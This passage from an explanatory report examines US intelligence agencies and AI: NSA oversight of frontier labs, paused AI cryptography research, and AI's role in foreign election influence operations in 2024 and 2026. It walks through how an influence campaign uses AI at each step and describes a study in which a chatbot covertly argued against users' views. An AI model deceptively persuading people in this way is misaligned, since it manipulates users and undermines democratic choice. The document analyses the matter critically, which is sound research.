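The NSA announced an AI Security Center in September 2023, two months after Joyce spoke at Aspen, to help protect AI systems from foreign threats. It now appears to be called the Super Intelligence Security Center, the name the NSA (2026) used in October when it published advice on handling AI incidents. The new name probably reflects a change of vocabulary across the government, so the NSA uses "SI" to mean AI in general. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that federal agencies have adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", although some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate.

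The NSA's website lists the centre under its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, one of the bodies Nakasone named when he said the government had lost ground with companies. Matishak reported in September 2026 that the Collaboration Center's place in the agency's reorganisation was still unclear. This uncertainty is awkward for an office that needs AI companies to trust it and contact it early.

President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that told agencies to develop a way to evaluate advanced AI's hacking abilities. It also sought to give the government and operators of critical infrastructure more access to frontier models, according to *AI cyber risks, China concerns dominate US hearing* (2026). VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA already examines unreleased models and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled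 back several. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime".

The White House has directed the national security agencies to help protect American AI from foreign threats. But Defense One found no dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI like the one for quantum computing, where recent orders gave the FBI and the intelligence community specific tasks.

Former officials made this point at a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July 2026. Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security for George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian spy agency, would today be "looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said counterintelligence had "lagged way behind", partly because the fight against terrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies.

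Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, expected AI to help catch human spies by doing analysis that people couldn't do alone. He also wanted stricter controls on exports of advanced chips. The two policies support each other, since stolen model weights are less useful to a country that is short of chips to run them.

The witnesses made a reasonable case that China has strong motives and long experience, but they didn't establish how often Chinese spies succeed against AI companies. The past thefts that Defense One mentions were mainly of military aircraft data, and distillation doesn't require stealing the weights. An agency that knew a frontier model had been stolen might well keep the theft secret, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that none has happened.

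### The NSA's request to stop work on cryptography

In 2026 the labs began to produce mathematical advances that might be more dangerous to lose than a model. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are too hard for anyone to solve in a useful time. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that their AI was making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

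On 2 December, the NSA (2026) said that the companies' discoveries, alongside quantum computing, presented "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. But in a joint statement the same day with the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, it said recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. Both statements can be true, because adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, so a weakness that takes years to exploit still endangers information that must stay secret for decades. Owners may also have to replace some devices that have cryptography built into their hardware.

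The next day *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused cryptography research at the NSA's request. Reuters then reported, in a story Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), that Google had paused too. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google's work had stopped in November, and one of them said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had complied.

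According to Reuters, the NSA is considering longer-lasting restrictions. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency might see significant findings first. Companies might also have to limit what their customers can do. Reuters couldn't determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

VandeHei wrote that one fear among intelligence officials is that China could steal the work. A mathematical discovery is in some ways harder to protect than model weights, because a thief might need only a few pages of notes or a conversation with someone who understood them.

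Anthropic and OpenAI replied jointly on 5 December, neither announcing nor denying a pause (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. They also said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They defended the research, saying that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

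OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more accommodating on a podcast the next day, saying the government had "correctly" decided that it gets to make such decisions. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and foreign companies could do the research anyway.

Both the NSA and the companies favour moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and doesn't share these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to it in the first half of 2027, several years early. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap also holds for cryptography, Chinese labs could find the same weaknesses before the two companies have finished, without stealing anything. A pause might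 still keep American labs from completing an attack that somebody could steal, but the upgrade would be needed anyway.

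## AI in foreign influence operations and election security

On 20 July 2023, the day Joyce told his Aspen audience that AI would favour defenders, his future boss, Timothy Haugh, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that generative AI would play a "slightly different" role in the coming election cycle, according to TechCentral. Haugh was then deputy commander of Cyber Command and the nominee for NSA director. He had worked on federal election defence in 2018, 2020 and 2022 and was concerned that foreign governments would use AI tools to meddle, The Washington Times (2023) reported.

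Officials use the term "influence operation" for a foreign state's covert or deceptive effort to change what people believe or how they vote. Much of the worry was about deepfakes, which are AI-made audio, images or video of real people saying or doing things they never did.

Others thought the change had already begun. On 12 July 2023 Michael Casey, the nominee to run ODNI's counterintelligence centre, told senators that "we're already seeing" how AI can enhance influence efforts (Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2024)). In January 2024 Christopher Wray, then FBI director, told a cybersecurity conference in New York that every election cycle "presents bigger challenges", although The Record's *FBI Director* also noted that the country's defences had improved. On 29 February he told an intelligence industry conference in Virginia that the country would face "more adversaries,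 moving at a faster pace, and enabled by new technology", as PBS's *The U.S. is bracing for complex threats to 2024 elections* (2024) reported. He also said AI was making foreign influence efforts "more realistic and more difficult to detect", according to KION's *AI will allow more foreign influence operations in 2024 election*.

Intelligence leaders' reassurances about election security mostly addressed worries other than AI. When Mary Louise Kelly asked CIA director William Burns at Aspen about the 2024 election, he said he didn't doubt that adversaries had the capacity or determination to cause problems, but he thought cooperation between agencies was "a lot stronger than it was in 2016 and even in 2020". He didn't mention AI in that answer, according to the CIA's transcript, *Fireside Chat with William Burns* (2023). His reassurance depends on how well the agencies cooperate.

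Joyce said at Aspen that AI was "pretty good at finding material created by artificial intelligence", so defenders would be able to look for malicious content. He was answering the moderator's question about hackers and phishing emails, so applying this to election deepfakes goes somewhat beyond what he said. Minutes earlier, he had said that the internet turned out to be as powerful for spreading falsehoods as for spreading truth, and that AI would bring both opportunity and risk (Aspen Security Forum).

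Paul Nakasone went furthest in playing down the threat. He had left the NSA in February 2024 worried about deepfakes and Chinese meddling, but on 21 October he told reporters in Washington that "both of those issues really are nonissues to me". He thought interfering in the presidential race was too risky for Beijing, which had targeted specific contests in 2022. He also said adversaries' use of ChatGPT wasn't having an impact, according to The Washington Times (2024). By then he sat on the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, so he had a closer view of the company than most people, but also a stake in whether its product was seen as a threat.

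### What AI changes, step by step

A foreign intelligence service might want voters in an American city to believe that officials are throwing away ballots. An AI model can write the claim in natural English and perhaps Spanish, so clumsy grammar no longer reveals a foreign writer. One employee can also use the model to produce hundreds of differently worded posts in the time it once took to write a few.

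The service would next tailor the message to different audiences. Veterans might see a version about disrespect for people who served, and young parents a version about wasting an evening in a queue. The service could then add false media, such as a recording in which an election clerk seems to confess. Finally, it has to get real people to see the material, believe it and pass it on. AI can generate a profile picture and posts for a fake account, but it can't easily attract followers who trust the account.

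On 15 May 2024, Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that AI let foreign actors produce authentic-looking, tailored messages more efficiently, at greater scale and for different languages and cultures. She said it also made it harder to tell who was behind them (Haines, *DNI Haines Opening Statement as Delivered to the SSCI*, 2024). Her example came from abroad, but by September officials were describing AI in operations aimed at Americans. The table combines ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) with reports on the accompanying briefing from Michigan Public (2024) and CyberScoop.

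| Step | Had officials seen AI used for it? | What they described |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Yes | Better translation in general; Iranian content in English and Spanish |
| Volume | Yes | Russia produced the most AI content about the election |
| Tailoring | Yes | Russia and Iran adapted polarising content faster and more convincingly |
| False media | Yes | Russian images, audio and video; AI news anchors from pro-China actors, though not to sway the election's outcome |
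| Distribution | Only at the edges | AI-made profile pictures on fake pro-China accounts |

ODNI thought the danger depended on whether foreign actors could get around the restrictions in commercial AI tools without being caught, build sophisticated models of their own, and target and spread what they made. The first two obstacles are now much easier to overcome, because anyone can download a capable model and run it outside its developer's control. Distribution is still hard. In 2024, ODNI found that Russia's AI content had been released and spread to varying degrees, and the distribution methods it listed were mostly old ones, such as fake news sites, supposed leaks and prominent people who repeat the material.

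### How the predictions held up in 2024

ODNI judged in September that generative AI was improving and speeding up parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionised them. An ODNI official at the briefing called it an "accelerant" and said "information operations are the threat, and AI is an enabler", Michigan Public reported. Haugh's phrase "slightly different" therefore looks about right. Wray was right about the pace but looks less right about detection, at least for that year, because officials also said in September that Russia, China and Iran lagged in making material that could fool existing detection tools.

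Nakasone was mostly correct about China. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early October 2024* (2024) found that China was not trying to influence the presidential race, while Russia preferred Donald Trump and Iran preferred Kamala Harris. A classified review that the agencies finished in 2025 found no evidence that any foreign adversary had successfully interfered in the presidential election. But according to Matishak's *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (2026), the review also found that Beijing had targeted specific races. This fits the pattern Nakasone described, although the targeting was still an issue for the candidates in those races.

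"Nonissue" is also too strong for fabricated media. The same week as his remark, ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024) reported that Russian actors had fabricated and spread content accusing the Democratic vice-presidential candidate of illegal activity earlier in his career. Analysts had found signs of manipulation in the files. ODNI expected more foreign social media posts before the vote, some probably made or enhanced with AI.

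The finding that nobody "successfully interfered" also calls for some caution. Matishak relied on anonymous sources, and a lack of evidence of success doesn't show how many people a false story persuaded. Still, nothing in the 2024 record supports the idea that deepfakes decided the presidential election.

### Detection and its limits

Joyce's claim held up reasonably well in 2024, but officials can only describe the fakes they found. If a foreign service had made a fake good enough to evade every detection tool, it wouldn't appear in ODNI's updates, and the tools' record would look just as good.

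Some false videos also contain little or no AI-generated material for a detector to find. ODNI judged that Russian influence actors had staged a video in which a woman claimed that Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run accident, and it cited the video as an example of less sophisticated methods. An AI detector could correctly classify the video as real footage, and some viewers would take that as proof that the woman's story was true.

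A fake released just before an election can be hard to counter in time. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake recording appeared in which a candidate seemed to discuss vote-rigging with a journalist. Haines told senators that people quickly showed it to be fake. But Slovak law restricts campaigning and media commentary in the last 48 hours, so news organisations and the government struggled to expose it. The candidate lost a very close election. Haines did not claim that the recording caused the defeat, and its effect is hard to separate from everything else that happened that week.

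Joyce gave no error rate, and even a detector with a low one can be wrong about most of the clips it flags. Suppose, with invented figures, that a platform checks a million clips, of which 1,000 are foreign fakes. A detector that catches 95 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest would flag 950 fakes and 19,980 other clips. Only about one flag in 22 would be correct. People would still have to examine the flagged clips and work out who made the fakes, because detecting AI content doesn't show whether it came from a Russian officer or an American teenager.

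### Whether AI can change people's minds

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI is considerably better than people at persuading. It out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Without this advantage, cheaper production would mostly give voters more material to ignore.

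Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to a covert operation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their experiment with 3,160 participants, a chatbot argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without disclosing that it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinion by 21 points.

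AI can be very persuasive, but in that experiment most of the effect disappeared when the persuasion was hidden, which is somewhat reassuring. However, a foreign intelligence service has to hide its identity but can argue openly. A fake American who openly argues about immigration might get results closer to the larger figure if it could get voters to talk to it for long enough, which is again a problem of distribution. The covert test also covered only one economic policy, and people may hold their views of candidates more firmly.

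### What happened to the units that tracked foreign influence

On 5 February 2025, Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in one of her first acts as attorney general. She wrote in a memo that the aim was to "free resources to address more pressing priorities" and end the risk of "further weaponization", according to CyberScoop (2025).

That August Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, cut back the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated the intelligence community's election work, and moved its core functions elsewhere in ODNI. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* argued that the unit was redundant because the National Intelligence Council and the counterintelligence centre already monitored foreign influence. It also accused the unit and its predecessors of helping the previous administration justify censorship. Its main example was from October 2020, when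 the predecessor office coordinated with Twitter, Facebook and Google on their responses to a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden's laptop, shortly before Twitter removed it. Gabbard's office did not claim that the officials had asked for the removal. It expected to save at least $7 million a year, about 1 percent of the $700 million it hoped to save across ODNI.

Critics rejected the argument that the centre was redundant. By law it exists until the end of 2028, but Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council said Gabbard was ending it "in all but name", Newsday reported. Just Security's *What Just Happened?* called it the last federal body dedicated to tracking foreign interference in American elections and society, since the administration had already closed related units at the State Department, Homeland Security, the FBI and the Justice Department.

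Both sides have a point, because the centre did more than one job. Other analysts can watch Russian propaganda, as Gabbard's office argued. But Haines had also described a system for notifying the targets of foreign operations and a group of specialists who could check suspicious media. State and local officials could request those checks through the FBI. Neither service requires the government to discuss content removal with social media companies, so a reform aimed at censorship could have ended those discussions and kept the warnings.

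### The 2026 midterms

Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026) quotes a CNN report from 1 November, before the vote, based on interviews with nearly a dozen election security experts. According to the report, intelligence officials were tracking "familiar efforts" by Russia, China and Iran, but the channels for warning election officials were at their weakest since 2016. Burns had described roughly the opposite at Aspen.

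Cooperation with companies had also weakened, according to *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Haines had pushed for more of it in August 2024, at an intelligence industry summit in Maryland. Her speech, *DNI Haines' As-Delivered Remarks at 2024 INSA/AFCEA Intelligence and National Security Summit* (Haines, 2024), was about how to share more with technology companies, a subject that remains more relevant than most of the predictions. She mentioned elections only in passing, to observe that these companies are often on the front lines of threats to them, and she neither raised the alarm about AI-made propaganda nor played it down.

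Much more public information is available about American campaigns' own use of AI than about foreign use. According to a count reported by Nieman Lab (2026), $187 million was spent on promoting AI-generated ads in the midterms, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024. About 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. By 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70 percent of which did not disclose it, according to Fortune (2026). Some were deepfakes of opponents, while others used AI in place of stock footage. None of this is evidence of foreign activity, but it makes foreign fakes harder to pick out because AI-made political videos are no longer unusual.

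### What the public can know about 2026

ODNI published updates 45, 30 and 15 days before the 2024 vote, and the first described how each country was using AI. The public record for 2026 depends much more on sources outside government. In *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence*, Tisler (2026) drew on threat reports from technology companies and independent monitors, which offer only "a glimpse" of changing tactics. Companies can see activity on their own services but can't intercept a foreign government's orders. In *Foreign Threats to U.S. Elections Are Maturing Faster Than the Defenses*, O'Neill (2026) doubted that the country's election security could adapt as quickly as foreign capabilities were growing.

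A low number of reported foreign deepfakes in 2026 would therefore be weaker evidence that few existed than it was in 2024, because people who saw them might have had no good way to report them.

Claims that foreign interference did happen are also harder to check. In a July 2026 address, President Trump alleged that China had sought to influence the 2020 election. He gave no evidence that elections had been disrupted, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026). Haines had testified in 2024 that the intelligence community assessed that China did not try to change the outcome of the 2020 presidential race. By October, Democrats on the intelligence committees had rehearsed how to respond if Trump alleged foreign interference in the midterms (CBS News' *Top intel Democrats say they've "war-gamed" how to react* (2026)).

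Congress requires the agencies to review foreign threats after an election. They released public versions of the reviews for 2020 and 2022, but the public learned the main findings for 2024 from anonymous sources, nearly two years after the vote. If the 2026 review also stays classified, voters will have to choose between politicians' accounts of it without seeing the evidence.
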